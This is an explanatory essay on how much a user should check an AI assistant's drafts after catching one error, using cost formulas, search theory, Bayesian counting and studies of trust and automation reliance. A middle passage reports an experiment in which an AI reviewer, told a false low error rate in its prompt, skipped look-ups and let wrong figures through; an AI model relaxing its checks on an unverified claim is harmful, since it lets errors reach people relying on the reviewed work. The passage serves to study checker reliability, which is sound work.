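# How One Caught Error Changes the Cost of Checking an AI Assistant

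## What can a user do after catching an assistant in an error, and what does each response cost?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that drafts text, answers questions or carries out tasks on request. Some of its output is wrong, and the wrong parts often read just as well as the right ones. Anyone who uses an assistant for work therefore has to decide, deliberately or not, how much of its output to check. A user who catches an error has to decide again, and the new decision applies to all later output, including the correct output, which may be most of it.

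In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) describes an analyst who asks an assistant for a one-page brief on three companies. The brief gives each company's revenue, net income and operating margin, nine figures in all, from the companies' quarterly filings. Writing it by hand takes 90 minutes. An analyst who checks the assistant's draft against the filings and fixes the errors finishes in 34 minutes, while one who reads the draft and sends it on without checking finishes in 6. Lijo's draft contains two wrong figures. In the version used here, it contains only one, an old quarter's net income for one of the companies, and the analyst happens to notice it.

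Correcting that one number takes little work. Any larger burden would come from how the analyst handles the next brief and the fifty after it.

### Three responses and who pays for them

The analyst can check later briefs more closely. If they used to skim drafts in 6 minutes and now read every draft against the filings, each later brief takes 28 minutes more, or slightly less when nothing needs fixing. Over fifty briefs, that adds up to about 23 hours at most. The remaining checking cost of the caught error is this extra checking on later outputs, which the analyst would not have done had the error gone unnoticed. It falls on the analyst or whoever pays for the analyst's hours. The extra checking may turn up other wrong figures, and a brief that takes 34 minutes is still 56 minutes faster than one done by hand.

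The analyst could instead stop using the assistant for this job and go back to spending 90 minutes on each brief. This takes more time from the same people, 56 minutes more per brief than checking the drafts and 84 more than skimming them. It may also hurt the brief's readers, because people copy figures wrongly too, and the analyst's own work may have more errors than the checked drafts did. Lijo counts the errors that get through in both the unaided and assisted workflows because a tool can sometimes catch the worker's own mistakes.

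Carrying on as before takes the analyst no extra time, but any wrong figures in later drafts go out, and the cost is "paid by someone, often someone else", as Lijo puts it. For illustration, he counts each wrong figure that gets out as 600 minutes, the ten hours it might take to find and undo the damage. The analyst's timesheet would show only the 6 minutes spent on the brief, so carrying on would look like the best of the three options to anyone who looked only at the timesheet.

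Carrying on as before can still be right. Below the break-even error rate, checking costs more than the errors it would catch, and one caught error does not prove that the assistant is above that rate. Lijo had a small current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, draft 140 briefs of this kind, and it made no errors of its own in any of them, so an analyst checking them all against the filings would have found nothing to fix.

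Users can also mix the responses. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to depend on automated systems, Lee and See (2004) point out that dependence is often a matter of degree and that people can trust one function of a system without trusting another. The analyst might check only the net income figures from now on, or do only the one company by hand.

### Trust, reliance and checking

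An analyst may check more after catching an error without having lost trust in the assistant, or may carry on as before despite no longer trusting it.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For the analyst, trust is more narrowly a belief about how reliable the drafts are, which one can compare with their actual reliability. Over-trust means underestimating the error rate, and under-trust means overestimating it. Reliance is acting on the output, in this case by sending the brief. Checking, or verification, is the effort of finding out whether the output is right, which one can measure in minutes, in look-ups, or in the share of the evidence that the user inspects. In Lee and See's view, trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage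 it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People also rely on systems they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students who doubted the accuracy of AI systems but relied on them heavily because an AI is available at any hour and nobody judges them for asking. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also described it as the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. Similarly, the analyst may think that one brief in five contains a wrong number and still send one unchecked because the meeting is in ten minutes.

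The opposite combination, trusting an assistant and still checking its answers, seems to be common among heavy users. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, and asked how far they trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked before acting on them. About two thirds said they double-checked. The correlation between trust and checking was .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17. Several respondents described checking as a standing habit. Likewise, the analyst may expect all nine figures to be right and still open the filings because the brief is going to the board.

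That null result is weaker than it looks, because Pyae measured trust and checking with one self-report question each. When he dropped five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, which is still compatible with zero but also with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded behaviour and did find a link. In that study, 199 people were given six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on about half of them, and a browser extension logged every page they opened. Some participants checked regardless of the question and others never did. This difference was associated mainly with their existing views of chatbots, including prior trust, rather than with anything about the particular answer. However, Yazan and colleagues measured this "prior" trust at the end of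 the session, so some of the low-trust participants may have been people who had just caught the chatbot in an error. Trust probably has some effect on checking, but not enough to infer one from the other.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, notes that chat records document what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If the analyst types that the net income figure is wrong, the log contains the complaint but not whether the analyst opens the filings for the next brief.

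Misjudging how often an assistant errs wastes time, and over-trust can waste more than under-trust. In Lijo's model of checking, if finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, someone who believes the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time someone spends dealing with uncaught errors. Someone who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes. These figures hold only where errors are frequent enough and take long enough to deal with that both users should be checking something. Under those conditions, an analyst who overreacts a little to the wrong net income figure loses less time than one who underreacts by as much.

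### How often it errs, and how often anyone notices

The error rate is the share of outputs with an error that matters, whether or not anyone notices it. Error visibility is the chance that the user notices such an error. From their own experience, users can learn only the product of the two.

Suppose one assistant puts a wrong figure in 20 of every 100 briefs, and the analyst catches 2 of them before the briefs go out. Another assistant puts a wrong figure in 2 of every 100 briefs, and the analyst catches both. The two assistants seem alike to the analyst, who catches 2 errors per 100 briefs from each, even though 18 wrong briefs from the first reach readers and none from the second do.

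Those 18 are escaped errors, meaning that they survived whatever checking there was and reached the people who use the work. A caught error is one that the user notices or is shown, before or after relying on it. An error can be both. If a board member calls about the wrong net income, the error escaped and the analyst then caught it, but only after it had affected the board member.

How many errors a user sees also depends partly on how much they check. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of a set of drafts and gave them to an AI reviewer that could look up only a fixed number of lines in the filings. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The reviewer was a language model, so the percentages don't carry over to human analysts. The general point that more checking catches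 more errors does carry over, because every draft contained an error and only the number of look-ups changed.

An analyst who starts checking after the first caught error will probably catch more of them and may conclude that the assistant is getting worse even though its error rate has not changed, while one who never checks can go on thinking well of it for a long time. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But after each question the survey went straight on to an attention check and a few ratings, so a participant who accepted every answer could see three wrong ones without catching any.

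### Two research traditions

Most of the older evidence on what people do with imperfect machines comes from two groups of researchers who had different worries.

Human-factors researchers worry that pilots, ship's crews, plant operators and others who supervise automated equipment check it too little. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Checking an automated aid less than its reliability and the stakes call for is usually called complacency. A related error is the commission error, in which someone follows an automated aid's wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices,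 and that simple practice does not cure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same over-reliance with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Researchers on judgment and decision-making worry that people abandon good tools. Decades of evidence show that simple statistical models usually forecast better than people do, and these researchers ask why people won't use them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Participants who had watched the model forecast, and therefore err, chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean choosing a human over a better algorithm, which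 people do especially after seeing the algorithm err.

These findings seem contradictory, since people have trusted machines enough to run ships aground but have also gone back to worse forecasts after seeing a machine make one mistake. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, places these two failures at opposite ends of a single spectrum. If there were only one spectrum, it would be hard to say which way a caught error should move the analyst along it.

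But the two traditions measured different behaviour. Human-factors studies look at how closely people watch a system that is already running, while Dietvorst and colleagues looked at whether people would use one at all. Their participants made a single choice that applied to every paid forecast that followed, and they couldn't choose to use the model and check it. In the brief example, the first behaviour is whether the analyst opens the filings, and the second is whether the analyst asks the assistant for a draft. Someone can stop using the assistant for financial figures and still accept its summaries unread. Errors were also easier to see in Dietvorst's experiments, because participants who watched the model saw the true outcome after each forecast, while the crew of the *Royal Majesty* had nobody giving them that feedback.

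Some direct evidence suggests that over-reliance and aversion are not opposite ends of one scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice, and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, 702 young, university-educated members of the public switched to follow wrong advice in 9% of trials and failed to follow correct advice in 45%. The 9% is a share of all those trials; a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice predicted a rate of about 18%. Among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%. The cadets resisted bad advice more than the public did without rejecting more good advice, as they should have if the two failures were on one scale.

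Several features of the experiment limit what this result shows. The cadets were already better at the task, and they took the survey three years after the public sample did. "Aversion" here means only that someone stuck with their first answer, which might reflect confidence in their own eyes rather than any attitude toward algorithms. Participants got feedback on accuracy only in the practice rounds, before any advice, so nobody was reacting to an AI error they had caught.

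Neither tradition was developed for chatbots, and Pyae notes two differences that matter here. In many of the older settings, users could not independently check a recommendation when they had to decide, and they could only accept or override it. A chatbot user can look the fact up, ask again, or ask where a number came from, and can do so several times before deciding. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could only keep the model or drop it, whereas an analyst with the filings open in another tab can first try options that take less effort than dropping the assistant.

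## How much checking is worth its cost at a given error rate?

An analyst checking a draft against the filings still has to decide when to stop. Another minute of checking is worth more when the draft is likely to be wrong, when errors are quick to find, and when letting an error out costs much more than fixing it. Lijo combines these quantities into a formula for how long to check. Most of the mathematics comes from the US Navy's wartime work on finding submarines.

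### The value of one more minute

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the analyst takes k minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long they have already looked. The chance that they haven't found it after V minutes is then e^(−V/k). With k = 5, the analyst misses 37% of errors after five minutes of checking, 14% after ten and 5% after fifteen. An error they find takes R minutes to repair, while one they miss loses them c minutes, which is more than R.

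After V minutes, the chance that the draft contained an error and that the analyst has missed it so far is q × e^(−V/k). If it is there, another minute finds it with a chance of about 1/k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The next minute of checking is therefore worth

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) / k

minutes, and the analyst should spend it as long as this comes to more than 1.

Before any checking, V is zero and the first minute is worth q × (c − R) / k. That exceeds 1 only if q is greater than k / (c − R), which is the break-even error rate. Below it, even the first minute costs more than it saves. Above it, the analyst should go on until the next minute is worth exactly 1, which happens when q × e^(−V/k) has fallen to k / (c − R). Solving for V gives the best checking time:

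V = k × ln(q / break-even rate)

The quantity q × e^(−V/k) is also the share of drafts that go out with an error. So an analyst who spends the optimal amount of time checking lets errors through at the break-even rate, however often the assistant errs.

In Lijo's worked example, checking a draft (k) takes 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and an escaped error does 600 minutes' worth of damage. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%, which is one wrong draft in 118. The table below applies the formula to several error rates. The cost columns include checking, repairs and the damage from escaped errors.

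| Error rate | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Cost per draft with that checking | Cost per draft with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 min | 5 | 3.0 min | 3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5 | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 8.5 | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 8.5 | 14.4 min | 30 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 8.5 | 25.8 min | 180 min |

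As the third column shows, replacing an assistant that errs in 30% of drafts with one that errs in 1% saves the analyst 17 minutes of checking per brief, but the brief's readers get as many wrong figures as before. They get fewer only when the error rate falls below 0.85%, even though the analyst then stops checking and every error reaches them. Above that rate, faster checking would help readers more than a better assistant would, because halving the time it takes to find errors would halve the number that reach them.

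Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so doubling the error rate adds about 3.5 minutes whether it goes from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 20%. If the analyst doubles their estimate of the error rate after finding the wrong net income figure, and both estimates are above break-even, they should spend an extra 3.5 minutes checking each brief for as long as the higher estimate lasts. Over fifty briefs that adds just under three hours, compared with 23 hours for switching from skimming to reading every draft against the filings. Whether one error justifies doubling the estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.

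All of these numbers depend on c, which Lijo did not measure. If an escaped error wastes an hour instead of ten, the break-even rate rises to 10%, and the briefs of an assistant that gets one in twenty wrong are not worth checking. If it wasted a hundred hours, the break-even rate would fall to 0.08%, and the same assistant's briefs would be worth checking for about 20 minutes each.

The formula also assumes that the analyst uses the assistant. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a related model in which the worker can instead do the job by hand. In that model, some tasks are worth delegating only because the worker can verify the result.

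### The cost of misjudging the error rate

The analyst does not know q and has to act on a belief about it. Suppose the assistant errs in 20% of briefs but the analyst believes it errs in 2%. They check each brief for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, saving 11.5 minutes. But ten times as many errors escape, in 8.5% of briefs instead of 0.85%. Each additional escaped error takes up 590 minutes more than repairing it would have, or an average of 45 minutes per brief. Subtracting the 11.5 minutes saved gives the 33.5-minute loss mentioned earlier.

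Now suppose the assistant errs in 2% of briefs but the analyst believes it errs in 20%. The analyst then spends 11.5 minutes more checking each brief than they should. The extra checking cuts the share of briefs with an uncaught error from 0.85% to 0.085%. That reduction is worth 4.5 minutes per brief, which leaves a smaller net loss of 7 minutes.

More generally, someone who believes the error rate to be m times lower than it is loses

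k × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. The k × (m − 1) is the additional damage and the k × ln m is the checking time saved. Tenfold over-trust (m = 10) costs 6.7k and tenfold under-trust (m = 1/10) costs 1.4k. Over-trust is worse because the damage grows in proportion to m while the time saved grows only with its logarithm. Someone with too little trust wastes time that also grows only with the logarithm, and gets a few more errors caught in return.

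A rough estimate of the error rate is enough, because smaller mistakes in either direction waste little time. With k = 5, an analyst who believes the rate is half its true value loses 1.5 minutes per draft, and one who believes it is double loses 1 minute.

Lijo advises anyone who must misjudge an assistant to "be wrong in the paranoid direction". In his example, this is good advice for a tenfold mistake only if the assistant errs in more than about 3% of drafts. The 6.7k loss applies only if the over-trusting analyst still checks a little, which requires a true error rate above ten times break-even. At a true rate of 2%, an analyst who believes it is 0.2% doesn't check at all and loses 2.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is 20% loses 7. If the true rate is below break-even, over-trust loses nothing, because the analyst shouldn't be checking anyway. So with an assistant that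 rarely errs, overreacting to a caught error can lose more time than trusting the assistant too much.

An analyst may also check too little despite having the right error rate. The formula depends on the error rate and the stakes only through the product q × (c − R), and Lijo assumes that the person checking counts all of c, including the part that other people bear. An analyst who counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, because someone else will spend the rest, will check for as long as one who counts all 600 but believes the error rate is a twelfth of its true value. An observer who sees only how long people check can't distinguish the two cases. Lijo encounters this problem in a study of consultants who worked faster and less accurately with an AI. They might have over-trusted it, or they might have judged correctly that little was at stake for them.

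### Where the formula comes from, and when it fails

Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the field to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War. Koopman (1957) published a result on how to divide a limited amount of searching between stretches of sea, any of which might hold the target. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives that result. A stretch of sea gets no searching unless the target is likely enough to be there, and above that threshold the effort grows with the logarithm of the probability. Lijo treats the draft as a single stretch of sea and the analyst's minutes as the searching.

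The exponential curve, e^(−V/k), also comes from work on searching at sea. Engler derives it by assuming that the searcher's path is random, so a ship may cross water it has already covered and can never be certain of having covered everything. He calls this realistic because navigational errors make even a systematic search partly random. The assumption fits a brief with nine figures less well, because an analyst can tick off each figure and be finished. Even if every draft contained an error, the formula would give 24 minutes of checking, less than the 28 minutes it takes to read the whole brief against the filings in Lijo's other example. This is because the exponential curve has no point at which the search is complete, so the formula gives no added value to finishing it.

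Lijo tried two other detection curves, one in which errors get harder to find the longer the analyst looks and one in which they get easier. Under both, the logarithmic rule fails and the escaped-error rate is no longer constant. The result about over-trust holds for any detection curve. Someone who believes errors are rarer never checks for longer and never lets fewer errors through, because the benefit of a given amount of checking is proportional to the believed error rate, while the time it takes is not. In his 12 numerical comparisons with the other curves, the over-trusting worker was faster and let more errors through in 11 and was no different in one. The exact loss of k × (m − 1 − ln m) depends on the exponential curve.

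The formula also assumes that the analyst sets a checking time in advance and keeps reading even after finding an error. A person who expects at most one error would more naturally stop after finding it. They would keep checking a draft with no error found only until the chance that it is wrong has fallen to the break-even rate. When errors are common, the analyst finds and fixes them in many drafts, so a smaller share of all drafts goes out wrong. In Lijo's example, 0.84% of drafts go out wrong when the assistant errs in 2% of them, 0.77% when it errs in 10%, and 0.60% when it errs in 30%. Oddly, slightly more drafts go out wrong when the assistant is better.

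Lijo also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repairs always work. He acknowledges that real checking finds errors in batches and that real repairs can leave something wrong. He leaves out false alarms, which would add repair time but would not let more errors escape.

For human checkers, the more worrying assumption may be that k stays the same as errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease. When targets were rare, participants became less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. In some experiments the paper cites, people missed 30% to 40% of targets when they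 were rare, up from 10%. The drop in willingness to report a target was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

If analysts behave like this, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the assistant improves, and more errors will escape than the formula predicts. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that null results went unpublished. A shadow on an X-ray is also more ambiguous than a net income figure, which either matches the filing or does not, so an analyst is more likely to stop looking too early than to find the wrong number and let it pass.

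### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on a checker whose beliefs he could set. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs like the analyst's on three companies. He took the figures from filings made after the reviewer's training data was collected, so it could not have memorised them, and planted one error in each wrong draft, such as transposed digits or another company's figure. He had fixed the number of look-ups in the runs described earlier, but here he let the reviewer choose. He told it in the prompt that looking up one line in a filing took 3 minutes and that an error that got out counted as a loss of ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was better than no check whenever the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

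In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The average number of look-ups rose roughly with the logarithm of that rate, but in 96% of these individual reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and checking nothing lost an expected 30, it checked everything in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything.

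The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none, depending on a single criterion. Papadakis, who supervised work on quality systems and inspection technology, found that practice in several manufacturing cases followed this criterion, although some of the plants never improved enough to stop inspecting. The rule assumes that someone monitors the process continuously and that no parts come from periods when it was out of control. An analyst who has just caught a wrong figure can't be sure that either condition holds.

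For the briefs, a partial check was slightly better than checking everything or nothing. In the fixed-look-up runs, a single look-up caught twice as many planted errors as picking a line at random would have. Lijo estimated that one look-up would have beaten both extremes by less than a minute per draft at an error rate of 2% and by about four minutes at 5%, so the reviewer lost little by not considering a partial check.

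The second test measured over-trust. Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and had the reviewer check them once knowing the true rate and once after being told it was 3%. When told 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer look-ups per brief, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. It let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Since 30% of the drafts contained an error, it missed about three quarters of the errors. Based on the time values in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage.

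At a stated error rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing most of the time and a good deal otherwise. It averaged 1.85 look-ups, and the formula gives about two with the detection speed that Lijo estimated from the fixed-look-up runs. The average alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the reviewer followed the formula closely.

In a third version, Lijo again stated a rate of 3% but added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. The instruction made almost no difference. The reviewer still made 7 fewer look-ups than when it knew the true rate, and 17.5% of briefs went out with wrong figures. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote in its reasoning that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

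The errors escaped because the reviewer did not look up a line that would have exposed them. Across the three versions, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up such a line, and all 16 escapes came from reviews where it had not. The false error rate did not make the reviewer more willing to accept a wrong figure after seeing evidence against it.

This is good evidence that a believed error rate can control how much a checker checks, but the checker was one language model with the costs written into its prompt. In all 20 reviews where the stated error rate was 2% and the model made at most one look-up, it compared the cost of checking with the expected cost of an error in writing. As Lijo says, a reviewer that does the sums it is given is following instructions. An analyst isn't given these costs and may not do the calculation. The experiment also could not test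 the prediction that the escaped-error rate stays constant as assistants improve. Nine look-ups exposed every planted error, so no errors escaped at stated rates of 10% or more, and there were almost no wrong drafts at the lower rates. Lijo reports no test of under-trust, so the claim that it costs less than over-trust rests on the mathematics alone.

The closest evidence on whether people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned them more money. Explanations also reduced this over-reliance, but only when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. They helped in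 hard mazes but not in easy ones, and they helped more when they were easier to follow. People therefore respond to the effort of checking and to the stakes in the direction that the formula requires. The experiments varied the difficulty and the reward but not how often the AI was wrong, so they don't show whether people also check more when they believe errors are more common.

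## How far should one caught error raise the estimated error rate, and how long should the extra checking last?

Doubling the estimated error rate after one wrong net income figure is about right for some analysts and far too much for others, depending on how much experience the earlier estimate was based on.

### Counting errors and clean drafts

An analyst who has never measured the error rate still has some belief about it, usually spread over many possible values. Statisticians often describe this belief with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its average is a / (a + b), and a person who holds it reasons as if they had already seen a errors and b clean drafts. Those counts can be real or guessed, so a and b need not be whole numbers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, a caught error adds 1 to a and a clean draft adds 1 to b.

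If the next draft contains an error, the estimate becomes (a + 1) / (a + b + 1). If the draft is clean, it becomes a / (a + b + 1). So the error leaves the estimate (a + 1) / a times as high as a clean draft would have. Since the best checking time is k times the logarithm of the estimate over the break-even rate, the caught error adds

k × ln(1 + 1/a)

minutes to the next draft, as long as both estimates are above break-even. The number of clean drafts drops out of this expression, and only the earlier errors count. Using the average of the belief in the formula is legitimate because, for any fixed checking time, expected cost is a straight-line function of the error rate. How uncertain the analyst is around that average makes no difference to the next draft.

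Suppose two analysts both start with an estimated error rate of 1%. One has seen 1 error in 100 drafts, or Beta(1, 99), and the other 10 in 1,000, or Beta(10, 990). With Lijo's example values (k = 5, R = 10, c = 600, break-even at one draft in 118), a caught error should add 3.5 minutes to the first analyst's next check and 0.5 minutes to the second's. The table follows both over later drafts, assuming all are clean, and adds a third analyst whose 1% is a guess with the weight of only ten drafts. The figures are illustrative and were calculated from the formula, not measured.

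| Past record | Estimate after one more clean draft | Estimate after a caught error | Extra checking on the next draft | Clean drafts until checking stops | Extra checking in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 errors in 10 | 0.91% | 10% | 12 min | 119 | 7.7 hours |
| 1 error in 100 | 0.99% | 1.98% | 3.5 min | 135 | 4.0 hours |
| 10 errors in 1,000 | 1.00% | 1.10% | 0.5 min | 297 | 1.9 hours |

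The analyst in the middle row spends 4.2 minutes checking the first brief after the error. That falls to 2.2 minutes after 50 clean briefs and 0.8 after 100. After 135, the estimated error rate reaches break-even and the checking stops. The last column shows the remaining checking time due to the caught error. It excludes checking the analyst would have done anyway, which in this case is only seven minutes.

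A longer record makes the reaction smaller but slower to fade, so the totals differ less than the first reactions do. In every row, the caught error delays the end of checking by 118 drafts. The break-even rate is one error in 118 drafts, so it takes 118 more drafts to offset one more error, whatever the earlier record was.

The amount of checking can differ a lot from the table for two reasons. An analyst with one error in 400 past drafts would raise the estimated error rate only to 0.5% after another error. That is still below break-even, so the analyst should carry on without checking. The 135 clean drafts may also never come, because the first analyst's estimate after the error gives an 18% chance of that many in a row. Another error will usually turn up first and add another 118 drafts.

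People are often said to lose trust in machines faster than they gain it, and the arithmetic partly justifies this. One clean draft moves the first analyst's estimate from 1% to 0.99%, while one error moves it to 1.98%, a change 99 times as large. Researchers who model human trust in robots also use the Beta distribution, but they let successes and failures carry different weights, as in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted such weights to data and found 4.54 for a failure and 3.79 for a success. The fitted weights therefore count a failure about a fifth more than a success, which is a small difference compared with the 99-fold asymmetry that the counting rule produces even though it gives both a weight of 1.

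### When simple counting misleads

The count treats every draft as a separate draw from the same urn. Assistants often don't err like that.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4, now an old model, had given to statistics students on a 38-task mock exam. They found errors in 167 of them, or 7%. But 13 tasks had no errors, and two had more than 30 each. In one of those two, the exam had introduced a new table and the model kept using the old one, which made almost half of its feedback on that task wrong. A student who caught this error and slightly raised their estimate for the whole exam would have trusted the feedback too much on that task and too little on the 13 error-free ones. The student would also have struggled to guess which other task had many errors, because the two bad tasks covered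 different topics and called for different kinds of work.

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls errors with a shared cause systematic and notes that one fix can remove all of them. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings, have no shared cause. The paper puts hallucinations in a separate category. Systematic errors may be a large part of the total, at least in small models. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) had a larger model write simple filters for the repeated mistakes of five small models on four tasks. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the top three filters caught a median of 37% of the bad outputs, with a range of 0% to 76%.

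The cause of the wrong net income figure therefore matters more to the analyst than the error itself. If the assistant took an old quarter's number because that company files late, it will probably do so again next quarter. Looking up that figure every time is then a better use of three minutes than spreading them over the whole brief. If the same error recurs, the analyst should treat it as the same event and not add another 118 drafts of checking for everything else.

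Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of work without sharing a cause. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested a system that reads clinical notes for details such as patients' housing and substance use. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. When results vary this much, a user does better to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Each record is shorter, so one error changes its estimated error rate more. Suppose the analyst with 1 error in 100 drafts splits that belief evenly over ten kinds of brief. Each kind starts with the record in the table's first row, and a caught error adds 12 minutes of checking to the next brief of the same kind and none to the other nine kinds. If the kinds are equally common, the extra checking averages 1.2 minutes per brief at first,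 instead of 3.5 with a single combined record.

A record also applies only to the model that produced it, and that model can change without the user knowing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. One name, deepseek-chat, stayed the same through several versions of the model. An update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at a particular task. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems its predecessor had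 solved, even though average accuracy rose.

It is reasonable to shrink both counts after a suspected update. If the analyst gives the old record of 10 errors in 1,000 drafts a tenth of its weight, it becomes 1 error in 100. The estimate stays at 1%, but the next caught error adds 3.5 minutes instead of 0.5. The analyst has to judge how much to shrink the counts, and none of these papers gives a number.

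The complication that adds the most checking time is that "clean" usually means only that nobody found an error. The table counted every later brief as clean, but a check of 4.2 minutes finds only 57% of errors, so a brief that passes it provides a little over half as much evidence as a truly clean one, and less still as the analyst shortens the checks. Allowing for this, the analyst in the middle row would still be checking for about two minutes per brief after 135 briefs, and the extra checking would total about twelve hours instead of four. Because shorter checks provide less evidence, the extra checking would in principle never quite end.

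Asking a second AI system to approve the drafts may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language models 84 cases that one model had judged wrongly with high confidence. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, although their answers on similar cases would have predicted about 50%. These were the first model's most confident errors, so the overlap on ordinary ones was smaller. Still, approval from a second model that tends to miss the same things should count for much less than a clean draft.

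### How many clean drafts are enough?

An analyst could avoid some of this by reading a run of drafts in full and then stopping. Lijo asks how many clean drafts would justify stopping. If n fully checked drafts are all clean, the highest error rate still compatible with them at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An analyst would therefore need about 3 / (break-even rate) clean drafts to show that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, the exact number is 352.

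Fully checking 352 briefs at 28 minutes each would take 164 hours. The 140 briefs in which the analyst found no errors by Claude Haiku 5.5 are far too few, because they rule out only error rates above 2.1%. Even a good assistant that errs at half the break-even rate has only a 22% chance of passing the test by producing 352 clean briefs in a row. The analyst should also count the error that prompted the audit unless he knows that its cause is gone. If he counts it, he needs about 560 briefs with no second error.

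*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that report no harm, but says to ask first how thoroughly the trials looked for harm. The same question applies to checking briefs. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line per brief. An analyst who checked that lightly and caught the same share would need about 1,100 clean briefs.

The rule requires far more than the 135 drafts in the table because it requires 95% confidence that the true error rate is below break-even. The Bayesian analyst stops when their best estimate reaches break-even, and accepts that the true rate may well be higher. Stopping there is right if the only aim is to lose as few minutes as possible. Ninety-five percent confidence suits someone who has to defend the decision to others or set a policy for a whole department. For a single analyst it would rarely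 be worth 164 hours, since near break-even the alternative is to go on checking for less than a minute per brief.

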